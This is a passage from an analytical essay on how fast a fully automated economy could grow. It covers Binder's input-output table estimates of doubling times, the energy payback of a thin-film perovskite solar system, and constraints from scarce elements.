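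Davidson and Hadshar put the maximum number of robots that the Earth could power at 100 trillion, if each used as little energy as a human body and together they used 5 percent of the sunlight. They use animals to set a more cautious limit on doubling speed. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, so Davidson and Hadshar think robot populations might eventually double within weeks or days.

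The comparison makes rapid doubling look easier for robots than it is, because a rat eats food that other organisms have already made, while a self-sufficient robot industry has to start from ore. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that factories and other equipment may get cheaper more slowly than robots, which would slow the growth of the whole system.

### What an input-output table records

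Comparing equipment with value added in manufacturing leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on. To include them, Binder used *input-output tables*, official accounts of what each industry buys from the others. He sets out the full calculation in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes such tables at several levels of detail. The most detailed covers 402 industries and comes out only for years ending in 2 or 7. Binder used the 2017 tables.

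Each column of a table lists what one industry uses to make its product. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how many dollars' worth of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Although the entries are in dollars, Binder considers them detailed enough to track physical quantities closely. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who developed the method, used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

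### Von Neumann's growth model

John von Neumann, who also designed the self-reproducing constructor, developed the mathematics for turning these recipes into a growth rate. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), which he first presented in 1932, he considered an economy that makes its goods mainly from other goods, as when steel is used to build the machines that make steel. He wanted to know how fast such an economy can grow if its industries stay in proportion.

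Suppose that industry i runs at level xᵢ. Each year, per unit of that level, it takes in aᵢⱼ of good j and puts out bᵢⱼ of it. If the whole economy is to grow by a factor α every year, this year's output of each good must cover next year's needs:

Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ α Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ for every good j

The good in shortest supply limits the growth factor α, so an economy grows fastest with the mix of industries that best relieves its worst shortage. Von Neumann proved that α always has a maximum.

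#### An example with two industries

Imagine an economy with only steel and machines, in which machines never wear out and can do either of two jobs:

- In the steel industry, a machine makes 3 tonnes of steel a year.
- In the machine industry, a machine builds 3 more machines a year and needs 1 tonne of steel for each.

The economy starts the year with 90 machines and 90 tonnes of steel. During the year, 60 machines make 180 tonnes of steel, while the other 30 use up the original 90 tonnes to build 90 more machines. The economy therefore ends the year with 180 machines and 180 tonnes of steel. Both quantities have doubled, so α is 2.

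A different split can do equally well for a year but then falls behind. With 45 machines in each industry, the economy still builds 90 new machines, the most its stock of steel allows. But it produces only 135 tonnes of steel, so in the second year it can build at most 135 machines instead of 180.

Consumption also slows growth. If people take half of each year's increase for their own use, 135 machines and 135 tonnes remain after the first year. The economy therefore grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in 1.7 years.

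Von Neumann assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs give twice the output. He also assumed unlimited supplies of labour and natural resources. No economy of his time had unlimited labour, but a fully automated one could build as many workers as it needed. Natural resources would still run short eventually, so the model applies only while they are plentiful.

### Why the US tables give a doubling time of about a year

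Binder kept the 398 goods that he could match to an industry of their own. He added two industries, one for robots and one for the data centres that would control them. With x as the list of all industries' outputs, his basic equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

A lists the inputs that each industry uses up in production, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. The output left after inputs and replacements becomes new equipment, which makes the economy grow at rate g. A computer then finds the mix of industries with the highest g.

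If labour is free and plants run the same hours as now, the economy's equipment produces 61 percent of its own value in new equipment each year (g = 0.61 a year). The new equipment also starts producing, so the economy doubles in 1.1 years.

In this economy, machinery would grow from today's 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to nearly 20 percent. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data Binder distrusts, less detailed tables for other rich countries give similar doubling times, from about 1.0 years for France to 1.8 years for Germany. Davidson and Hadshar also arrived at about a year, but this adds little support because Binder and a colleague suggested the method Davidson and Hadshar trust more.

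The table shows how the doubling time, in months, changes as Binder makes the calculation more realistic. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that industry has to pay for its labour from the second row on.

| Assumption | Plants keep present hours | Plants run day and night, with maintenance stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Industry pays for robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
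| Mining, including oil and gas, needs twice as much equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New buildings wait 6 months and equipment 1 month before use | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. Mining costs have little effect on this estimate, which doesn't address whether the metals would last.

#### Dearer robots

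The central case assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces about four workers by working around the clock, and a $425,000 server that replaces 130. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing, the doubling time in the day-and-night case rises from 11 months to 18. That is a substantial increase, although Binder writes in his August 2026 article that a tenfold rise in these costs would not affect growth significantly. The computing figure also depends on an estimate of the human brain's processing power, for which plausible values span four orders of magnitude, so costs could be higher still.

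#### Construction delays

Materials on a building site produce nothing while the rest of the economy grows. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder illustrates the effect with an economy that has a single industry. If it would grow at rate a without delays, and new equipment takes L years to come into use, its actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

If a = 0.7, industry doubles in about a year without delays. A six-month delay reduces g to 0.54 and lengthens the doubling time to about 15 months. With the same delay, making the equipment ten times as productive would raise g only about fourfold, to about 2.3. Delays therefore have little effect on a slow-growing economy but severely limit a very fast one. An industry could double every few days only if its new factories opened within days.

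Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, much faster than usual. The average delay before building materials become useful is only about half the construction time, because some arrive near the end. Even if this delay averaged two years, the doubling time in the day-and-night case would rise only from 11 months to about 17.

#### Consumption and solar power

The last row of the table uses a standard economic model of how much a society would save. In the August article, Binder instead assumes that people consume half of all output, which gives a doubling time of 20 months. He expects competing firms and countries to reinvest more than half. Consumption slows growth more than any other item in the table, and it depends on choices that can't be predicted from production data.

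The table allows for a switch away from fossil fuels only roughly, as part of the doubled equipment for mining. Binder also modelled the switch directly, using solar panels with four hours of battery storage at the costs projected for 2030. In the day-and-night case, the economy's doubling time would be about 18 months before any delays or consumption, compared with 12 months in the table. This case is closer to the resource argument, in which machines cover the land with panels. Four hours of storage can't last through a night, so an economy that ran entirely on solar power would need more batteries or have to stop work after dark.

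### Faster growth with other methods

Companies now choose production methods that save labour because workers are expensive. With cheap robots, other methods would allow faster growth. In Part 3, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months without any new inventions.

Some of the gain comes from leaving out things that only people need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Binder is most confident about this change, which brings the doubling time to between nine and ten months if construction is also fast. A plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and Binder thinks AI could close about a third of that gap through better management. Davidson and Hadshar expect a much larger, threefold gain from better-run firms.

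Builders could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the total stock for most of its life. Finally, robots could revive older methods that used more workers and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better investment than a modern one with five, because robot labour would cost only about 8 percent of present wages by Binder's estimate. US tables show that the economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with machines.

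The estimate of four to eight months deserves less confidence than the estimate of one year. Binder found only 97 of the 398 goods similar enough to compare across the decades. For the cheaper equipment, he relied on guesses by the AI model Claude, not measurements, of how far each type could change.

An engineer who commented on Part 3 estimated a doubling time of five weeks, mostly by assuming every machine would be a fifth of its normal size, since most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. The engineer lists ovens and electric motors as exceptions, and an industry that smelts its own metal needs a lot of both.

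### The slower start

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The present economy has few robots and too few machine tools to make them quickly, like the two-industry economy when it was short of steel. Binder modelled the transition with a simpler table of 71 industries. In this model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, and robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

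At first, investors would compete for scarce machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise. Factories might even employ more people than before while the boom lasted.

Human energy use would have to double 10 or 11 times to equal all the sunlight that reaches the land. If the whole world followed Binder's path for US electricity for the first six years after full automation and then doubled every year, this would take about 15 years in total. If it instead doubled every 26 months after those six years, it would take about 25. These figures ignore every physical limit. But after six years the economy would be only four times its present size, so governments would have time to see the expansion coming before it filled the land.

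### Tasks that resist automation

An economy in which machines do almost everything can still depend on the few tasks they can't do. The economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity would have grown 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023, even with the same improvements in machines.

Binder replies that workers replaced by machines can move to the remaining tasks. If people still have to do one task in 20, the whole workforce can concentrate on those tasks, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. He notes that growth depends mainly on mining, construction, manufacturing and energy, so it doesn't matter whether machines can replace lawyers or babysitters.

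Displaced workers could fill the remaining jobs for the first few doublings if they can learn them, though a former cashier may not be able to repair equipment in a chip plant. The argument is much weaker for growth on a planetary scale. A 20-fold increase would bring human energy use to 380 terawatts, about 1.4 percent of the sunlight on land. Using all of that sunlight would require the economy to grow about 1,400-fold, so people could remain necessary for no more than one task in 1,400.

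### Slow adoption and low forecasts

Companies have so far gained little from using AI. In survey results that the economist Nick Bloom presented at Princeton (2026), 78 percent of firms used some form of AI, but 91 percent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. However, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He cautioned that it would take several more periods of such growth to confirm a trend.

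Binder thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, which matters little when nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The survey mostly reflects AI that assists employees, so it is weak evidence about robots that could run a mine without human workers.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, expects far less from AI. He estimated in Fortune (2024) that it would meaningfully affect only 4.6 percent of tasks in the US economy within a decade. According to MIT Sloan's summary of his research, AI could replace or assist with nearly 20 percent of tasks, but profitably in only about a quarter of those cases. Acemoglu multiplied the 4.6 percent by an average productivity gain of about 14 percent to get a total gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. In June 2026, his estimate was still about 0.55 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026,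 *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

Binder objects that this forecast essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* he argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He accepts that this may be right but calls it "a claim about technology rather than economics". Acemoglu's method also counts only savings on existing work. Even if AI made every task 14 percent more productive, the method would give a one-time gain of 14 percent, because it doesn't account for workers that a factory can build. Neither calculation can settle the underlying disagreement, which is about how many tasks machines will take over and when.

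FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that sharply falling research productivity undermines forecasts of explosive growth driven by research. This objection doesn't affect Binder's estimate of one year, since he assumes no new technology. It is a bigger problem for the later fall in doubling time to weeks or days, which would require much better machines.

### Possible or likely?

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair, because Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots did nearly all the work of producing goods, and the input-output tables don't show when robots will be able to do that. He also argues that competition would make such growth hard to prevent,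 but that argument is about the choices of governments and companies and has to be judged separately from the calculations.

The second premise of the resource argument requires only that self-replicating machines could double quickly if they existed. Binder estimates a doubling time of one to three years for an economy that has completed the transition, which supports this premise. The case for doubling in weeks or days is much weaker because it relies on extrapolating learning curves far beyond the data and on comparisons with animals.

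### What the tables leave out

The tables average many plants into each industry, which can hide bottlenecks. Chip plants, for example, depend on machines that few companies can make. The tables show what chipmakers spend on equipment, but not whether the suppliers could double their output every year. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, so he assumes it could make the goods it now imports with the same equipment per dollar of output as its own industries use.

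Constant returns to scale are realistic only while there is room for another mine and another power station. The tables don't record how much land and sunlight remain or how much heat the factories release. They also count energy as dollars spent on fuel or electricity. An economy that runs on solar panels must recover the energy used to make them before it has any to spare for growth, which sets a separate limit on its doubling time.

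## How soon could solar power repay the energy used to build it?

A new solar plant takes roughly one to two years to generate as much energy as it took to build. Binder has designed, on paper, a much lighter system that could do so in about ten days. After allowing for factories and delays, he calculates that this system could double every 16 days at best. The design depends on a solar film that nobody yet makes on an industrial scale.

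### Why payback time limits growth

The *embodied energy* of an object is all the energy spent to make it, from raw material to finished product. The *energy payback time* of a power source is the time it takes to produce as much energy as was spent to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days.

Imagine a colony of machines that runs entirely on such panels and spends all their output on making more. Each day it can add a tenth to its stock of panels. The new panels also contribute, so the colony doubles in about seven days instead of ten. In general, if T is the payback time, the growth rate g and the doubling time have these limits:

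g ≤ 1/T, and doubling time ≥ 0.69 × T

This limit applies even if labour, land and materials cost nothing. A real colony would also use power for other purposes, such as building robots and running computers. If half of its power went into making new panels, its shortest doubling time would be twice as long.

### The payback time of today's solar plants

In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (June 2026), Binder returns to the US input-output tables to calculate how long each industry would need to produce enough of its own product to replace its equipment, including the equipment its suppliers use. He assumes that robots do all the work and that factories run as hard as they could in an emergency. He does the calculation for the present economy and for one that runs on solar electricity instead of fossil fuels.

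| Industry | Payback time, present energy sources | Payback time, solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Shortest doubling time of the whole economy** | **7 months** | **17 months** |

Energy takes the longest to repay its inputs in both economies, but by a much wider margin in the solar one, where electricity takes 20 times as long as machine tools. Electricity alone would keep the solar economy from doubling in less than 13 months. The whole economy takes longer to double because each industry also needs equipment from the others.

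#### A check against life-cycle studies

In life-cycle studies, engineers instead list every component of a solar plant and add up the energy that goes into each, from mining its materials to scrapping it. Smith, Sekar and colleagues (2024) did this in *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* for a 100-megawatt plant with silicon panels that turn to follow the Sun. They found a payback time of 0.6 years in Kansas, their benchmark, compared with 0.5 years in Phoenix and 1.2 years in Seattle.

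These times look much shorter than Binder's 1.6 years, mainly because of an accounting convention. Smith and colleagues count each unit of solar electricity as about three units of energy, the amount of fuel that ordinary power stations would have burned to produce it. Without that credit, the Kansas figure rises to about 1.9 years. However, the study also counts the electricity used by panel factories in terms of the fuel burned to generate it, and an all-electric economy would not burn that fuel. A comparable figure for such an economy therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.9 years, a range that includes Binder's estimate.

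Other recent estimates are similar. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, estimate that present systems repay their energy in about one year, depending on location. Sekkat, Dong and colleagues (2026) report a median of 1.5 years for silicon panels across the published studies they review in *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment*. Older studies tend to overstate the energy now needed to make panels. According to pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026), manufacturers now make thinner silicon wafers and waste less silicon in sawing, which has markedly reduced the environmental impact of panels.

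#### Power after dark

Life-cycle studies of solar panels normally leave out storage. In *Photovoltaics beyond the panel*, Beck (2026) calculates the energy payback time for a power system that must deliver electricity reliably. Beck starts with large solar plants in Central Europe, whose embodied energy is 2.0 to 2.2 megawatt-hours per kilowatt of capacity. Each kilowatt generates 1.1 to 1.2 megawatt-hours a year, so the plants repay that energy in 1.7 to 2 years.

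Beck then considers a mix of 80 percent wind and 20 percent solar power. Without storage, the mix returns 11 to 16 times the energy put into it over its life. With 24 hours of battery storage, it returns only 0.7 to 2.3 times that energy, so at the low end of the range it never returns all the energy put into it.

The low end of this range is hard to reconcile with prices. Philipps and Warmuth count solar and wind plants with batteries among the cheapest sources of round-the-clock power, which would be surprising if the plants used more energy than they delivered. But making today's batteries could easily take more energy than making the panels that charge them, so a system that must double quickly needs a different kind of battery or has to stop working at night.

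### Why thinner equipment saves more than better chemistry

Engineers could shorten the payback time by spending less energy on each kilogram of material or by using less material. Physics limits the first option, because turning a given raw material into a given product always takes at least a certain amount of energy, called the *thermodynamic minimum*. This minimum is the same whatever machinery is used, and chemists can calculate it from standard tables.

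Binder compared this minimum with the energy that industry now uses for 123 materials. Four that matter in his design are:

| Material | Energy used now (megajoules per kilogram) | Thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |

The gap between present energy use and the minimum is smaller than it looks, because the figures for present use count the fuel burned to generate electricity rather than the electricity itself. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Copper's minimum is below zero because the sulphur in its ore releases more energy when it reacts with oxygen than it takes to free the metal. Producing copper still uses a lot of energy, because miners have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for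 each tonne of metal.

If every process in Binder's solar power system used only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, the payback time would fall only by a factor of three or four. Using less material can save much more, because most materials take roughly similar amounts of energy per kilogram to produce, while one layer of a panel can be thousands of times thinner than another.

### A plastic film in place of a panel

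Most of a conventional panel's weight is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years or more. A fast-growing system gains little from lasting that long, so Binder designs every part of his system to last one year.

His panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over soil. Machines unroll it across the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, generate the electricity in a stack called a tandem cell. The upper layer absorbs visible light, and the lower one absorbs the near-infrared light that passes through. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, about a hundredth of the width of a human hair.

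| Part of the film | Mass per square metre | Embodied energy per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic sheets | 68 grams | 1.90 megajoules |
| Aluminium oxide moisture barriers | 6 grams | 1.20 megajoules |
| Perovskite layers | 5 grams | 0.29 megajoules |
| Steel staples | 11 grams | 0.14 megajoules |
| Other coatings and contacts | 10 grams | 0.23 megajoules |
| Forming and laminating | none | 0.32 megajoules |
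| **Total** | **100 grams** | **4.08 megajoules** |

The film weighs about a hundredth as much as a glass panel of the same size. The perovskite accounts for only 7 percent of the energy used to make the film, and most of the rest goes into protecting the perovskite.

A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Binder assumes that the film converts 25 percent of this into electricity and then loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and resistance:

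200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

At 40 joules a second, the film takes 102,000 seconds to produce 4.08 megajoules. Its payback time is therefore about 28 hours.

The 25 percent efficiency is at the top of the range Binder expects for finished modules. It is still realistic, since Sekkat and colleagues note a record of 30.1 percent for small all-perovskite tandem cells.

### From the film to a working power system

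In Binder's design, copper cables carry power from each hectare of film to a converter, which raises the voltage for long-distance transmission to a factory. The cables and converter add 1.9 megajoules per square metre to the energy used to build the system, bringing the payback time to 1.7 days.

Transmitting the power over long distances adds much more to the energy needed for construction. A 1,000-kilometre line needs thick aluminium conductors and thousands of steel towers. Without storage, the line must be sized for the midday peak even though it is idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor as a line that carries the same total energy at a steady rate.

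To even out the power supply, Binder chose iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal when they charge and let the metal rust when they discharge. They waste 45 percent of the energy they take in, compared with 10 to 15 percent for lithium-ion batteries. But lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material per unit of energy stored, and iron ore takes almost no energy to produce. Building an iron-air battery takes 3.8 megajoules for each megajoule it can deliver per charge. The design includes enough of them to supply about twelve hours of average output.

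| Transmission distance | Payback time without storage | Payback time with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kilometres | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 kilometres | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 kilometres | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 kilometres | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 kilometres | 43 days | 28 days |

At 1,000 kilometres, storage saves more energy on the line than the batteries take to make. Cables, converters and the line then account for 6.6 of the 10.4 days, batteries for 2.0 and the film for 1.8. The film's share is larger than before because the system needs 50% more film to make up for losses in the batteries and the line.

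Binder uses 1,000 kilometres as his main case because sunlight, ore and factories are often far apart. A colony that made most things where it used them could have a much shorter payback time.

### How factories and delays slow the doubling

With a payback time of 10.4 days, the system could double in about seven days if its factories already existed and worked instantly. Delays slow this growth. If τ days pass between using energy to build equipment and getting the first power from it, the delay effectively multiplies the energy needed by e^(gτ), where g is the continuous growth rate per day.

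Binder estimates that the wait averages 2.4 days if all the factories are close together. Refining copper takes a week but uses little of the total energy. Most of the wait comes at the end, when a finished field of film can't generate power until sunrise.

The factories also take energy to build. An aluminium smelting cell in Binder's design embodies 2.6 terajoules, and the metal it makes in a year embodies 62 terajoules, so the cell takes about 16 days to make metal that embodies as much energy as the cell itself. In a slow-growing economy, the energy used to build a smelter is negligible because it is spread over decades of output. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old and have made little metal, so each tonne accounts for a large share of the energy used to build its smelter.

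Binder adds up these costs for 36 processes, from smelting to transport. With the factories included, the payback time depends on the growth rate itself:

T = T₀ + g × K, where g × T = 1

T₀ is the payback time for the system alone, 10.4 days. K combines the energy each process uses with the time its plant needs to repay its own energy, and equals 154 when time is in days. The solution is a growth rate of 5.4 percent a day and a payback time of almost 19 days, so the factories add about eight days.

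| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| The solar system alone | 7 days |
| The system and delays in making and installing it | 9 days |
| The system and its factories, without delays | 13 days |
| The system, its factories and all these delays | 16 days |

The last row includes the time to build each factory. Most would take two to three weeks, but an aluminium smelter would take up to five because its lining cracks if heated too quickly. Slow deliveries matter less than one might expect. Even with delays of up to twelve days at every step between mine and solar field, Binder's shortest doubling times range from about ten days to a month across the designs he considers.

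At 16 days per doubling, the system could grow about 250-fold in just over four months. The designers of the auxon colony, the desert machines described earlier, expected a single doubling to take three to six months.

### How well do the assumptions hold up?

#### Energy needed to make the film

The film's embodied energy is the least reliable number in the calculation. Sekkat and colleagues report a median payback time of 0.33 years, or four months, for all-perovskite tandem panels in published studies. This is about a hundred times as long as Binder's 28 hours for the bare film. The gap would be wider by Binder's method, because the studies also count the fuel the panels save, which shortens their payback time.

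Part of the gap reflects real savings in the design. The published studies mostly describe laboratory devices. Much of the energy used to make these devices goes into vacuum equipment, protective layers and transparent contacts, which often contain the scarce metal indium. Binder replaces the indium with a zinc compound and uses thin plastic for protection. But nobody has measured how much energy a factory would need to coat this plastic with several very thin, almost flawless layers.

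If the film took ten times as much energy as Binder estimates, the payback time of his 1,000-kilometre system would rise from 10 days to 26. If it took a hundred times as much, the payback time would be about six months, and the system could double no faster than every four months, even before counting the factories and delays.

Binder developed the design with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, and used its successor, Opus 4.8, to estimate the materials and construction time for each factory. He checked the factories against today's industries. Most were between one and six times lighter for the same work, though his transport fleet was 19 times lighter. When he used the present economy's equipment instead, the doubling time without delays rose from 13 days to 32. Errors in the factory estimates could therefore double or triple the doubling time, but they are unlikely to raise it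 from weeks to years.

Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, although he considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over many components. Small errors should therefore tend to cancel out. An error that affects the whole film, such as underestimating the energy needed to apply thin coatings, is less likely to do so.

#### A year outdoors

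Moisture damages perovskite, and the plastic film has to keep moisture out for the year that Binder's design requires. Some works give perovskite modules a short life; *Green solvents, materials, and lead-free semiconductors for sustainable fabrication* puts it at one to five years. Some small cells have been outdoors for more than a year. *LLM tools in the prediction of the stability of perovskite solar cells* (2025) reproduces measurements of two such cells in Berlin from 2021 to 2024. Each had a single perovskite layer, so they are only indirect evidence about a tandem film.

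Laboratory tests may also miss some faults. *Lessons from Chalcopyrites for Scaling Thin Film Perovskite Photovoltaic Technology* (2025) notes that perovskite developers rely mainly on accelerated tests and have little field data. Long outdoor exposure of an older kind of thin solar panel revealed problems that indoor tests had missed, including moisture seeping in through the edge seals.

Durability matters for ordinary panels. *Comparing Environmental Impacts of Single-Junction Silicon and Silicon/Perovskite Tandem Photovoltaics* concludes that, to be better for the environment than silicon alone, tandem panels with silicon should lose no more than 1 percent of their output a year, or 3 percent if they collect light on both sides. A fast-growing system could tolerate much larger losses. If it doubles every 16 days, only about 7 percent of the film ever laid is more than two months old,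 so growth would barely slow if the film failed at that age.

Short-lived film would be a greater burden after growth stopped. Replacing the entire system every year would take about 3 percent of its energy output. If the film lasted only a month and everything else lasted a year, replacement would take about 8 percent, leaving about 92 percent for other uses.

#### Battery catalysts

The batteries need a catalyst that helps oxygen from the air react with the iron. Researchers have shown that the catalyst in Binder's design works for hundreds of hours, well short of a year (8,760 hours). Binder calls this the biggest open assumption about the batteries, but failure would have modest consequences. Simpler catalysts would lower the share of energy recovered from 55 percent to about 50 percent. Even without batteries, the 1,000-kilometre system could double in 23 days instead of 16.

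#### Robots that install everything

Binder assumes that robots using about one kilowatt each install the equipment as quickly as human crews would. The robots would need negligible energy but would have a large amount of work to do. To grow from one terawatt to two, the system would have to lay about 38,000 square kilometres of film, nearly the area of Switzerland. By Binder's figures, installing the remaining equipment within 16 days would take roughly 1.5 million robots working around the clock, and the next doubling would take twice as many.

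Robots with the necessary skills do not yet exist. The estimate of 16 days is also more realistic for deserts and plains than for land in general, because clearing forests or levelling slopes before rolling out film would take extra time and energy.

#### Waste

A system that lasts one year produces its own weight in waste every year unless its owners recycle it. Meeting the world's present energy use of 19 terawatts this way would produce about 70 million tonnes of waste film a year. Sekkat and colleagues expect silicon panels to produce a total of 160 million tonnes of waste by 2050, and the film would exceed that in less than three years. The batteries would weigh several times as much as the film, though they consist mostly of iron compounds that smelters might reuse.

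The discarded film would also contain about a million tonnes of lead a year. Factories could in principle recover the lead, because mild solvents dissolve perovskite. But the tin and lead salts in all-perovskite tandems dissolve together and are hard to separate, and nobody has yet shown that materials from an old panel can go straight into a new one. The waste would be a serious problem for people living nearby but would do little to slow the machines.

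### Why the design leaves out fossil fuels and nuclear power

Wind and hydroelectric power are too limited in scale for the growth Binder considers. Fossil fuels and nuclear power could supply much more, and at the limits of physics their payback times would be days to weeks, like solar power's.

Binder sets fossil fuels aside because supplies are finite and burning them releases carbon dioxide. Only the limited supply would restrain machines indifferent to the climate. Fossil fuels could speed up the early stages of growth, since the economy in his tables doubles in 7 months with present energy sources and in 17 months with solar power. He expects emissions to become enormous long before the fuel runs out.

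Nuclear power stations take a long time to build. Suppose a station could repay its energy in two weeks of operation, but that energy had to be used an average of two years before the station started operating. The formula for construction delays in the previous section gives a doubling time of about six months. That is much longer than 16 days but still very fast by historical standards, so Binder's choice of solar power matters more to whether growth could take weeks than to whether it could take years. He considers fusion speculative and expects fusion plants to take even longer to build.

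### Other industries could still set the pace

The payback time of solar power sets only a lower limit on the doubling time of an economy that depends on it. Even if energy were free, the present economy in Binder's tables would need about five and a half months to double, compared with seven months now, because industries such as machine tools and steel would then be the bottleneck. For a whole economy to double in weeks, it would not be enough to have a solar film that repaid the energy used to build it in days. Every other important industry would need a similarly drastic redesign.

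Binder thinks that mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and need more advanced manufacturing. The plant that makes the fairly simple silicon switches in his power converters must run for 151 days to repay the energy used to build it, almost ten times as long as the aluminium smelter. The design needs few of these switches, so the plant adds little to the total, but robots and computers would need many more chips, with much finer features.

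Some algae double every few hours, but they can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances, so they aren't a model for a faster power system. Binder leaves molecular-scale manufacturing out of the design and argues that it would face much the same constraints if it had to store power overnight and transmit it far. He can't rule out that tiny machines using power where they collect it could double their energy production in several days.

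## Would raw materials run out first?

Fast-growing machines would run short of several scarce elements long before they covered the land, starting with caesium and iodine. The common elements that make up most of their weight would last much longer. Engineers could probably design around most of the shortages, often with some loss of speed, so scarcity is more likely to slow growth than to stop it.

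### How much metal is in the ground?

*Reserves* are deposits that companies could mine profitably now. *Resources* also include known or likely deposits that are still too poor, deep or uncertain to mine. Both are tiny compared with the amount in the Earth's crust. Copper makes up about 63 parts per million of the crust, according to the US Geological Survey's page *Tin Statistics and Information*. At that concentration, the top kilometre of rock under the land holds about 25 trillion tonnes of copper, compared with 1.5 billion tonnes in known resources.

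Reserves can grow even while companies mine them. In 1970 the world had about 280 million tonnes of copper reserves. Mines have since produced about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million tonnes. USGS (2026) compares reserves to a mining company's working inventory, because companies explore only as far as their business requires. A design is therefore not impossible just because it needs more than the present reserves.

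Extracting a tonne of metal from poorer ore takes more energy, because crushing a tonne of rock takes about the same energy however little metal it contains. A tonne of copper now requires 200 tonnes of rock. It would require 400 tonnes if the ore were half as rich, and about 16,000 tonnes, 80 times as much as today, if it came from average crust. If energy use rose in proportion, a kilogram of copper from average crust would take about 3,000 megajoules instead of 37, and the payback time of Binder's solar system would rise from 10 days to about 40.

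That estimate is optimistic. Copper in ordinary rock is mostly scattered through other minerals, whereas ore contains separate grains that a mill can sort out. Machines would have to break ordinary rock down chemically, which takes much more energy than crushing it.

### What would the lightest solar design need?

Binder calculated how much of each element his system of plastic solar film, power lines and iron-air batteries would need at four sizes. The smallest, 18 terawatts, is close to present human energy use, and the largest is his figure for all land. The table gives his amounts in millions of tonnes. The last column, calculated from them, shows the size at which the system would need more of each element than the world's reserves contain.

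| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources | Exceeds reserves at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | under 0.19 | no figure | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 90,000 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 | no figure | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 350 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1.1 PW |
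| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | 2,000 | 1.6 PW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 260,000 | 3.2 PW |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 | not reached |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | 7,500,000 | not reached |

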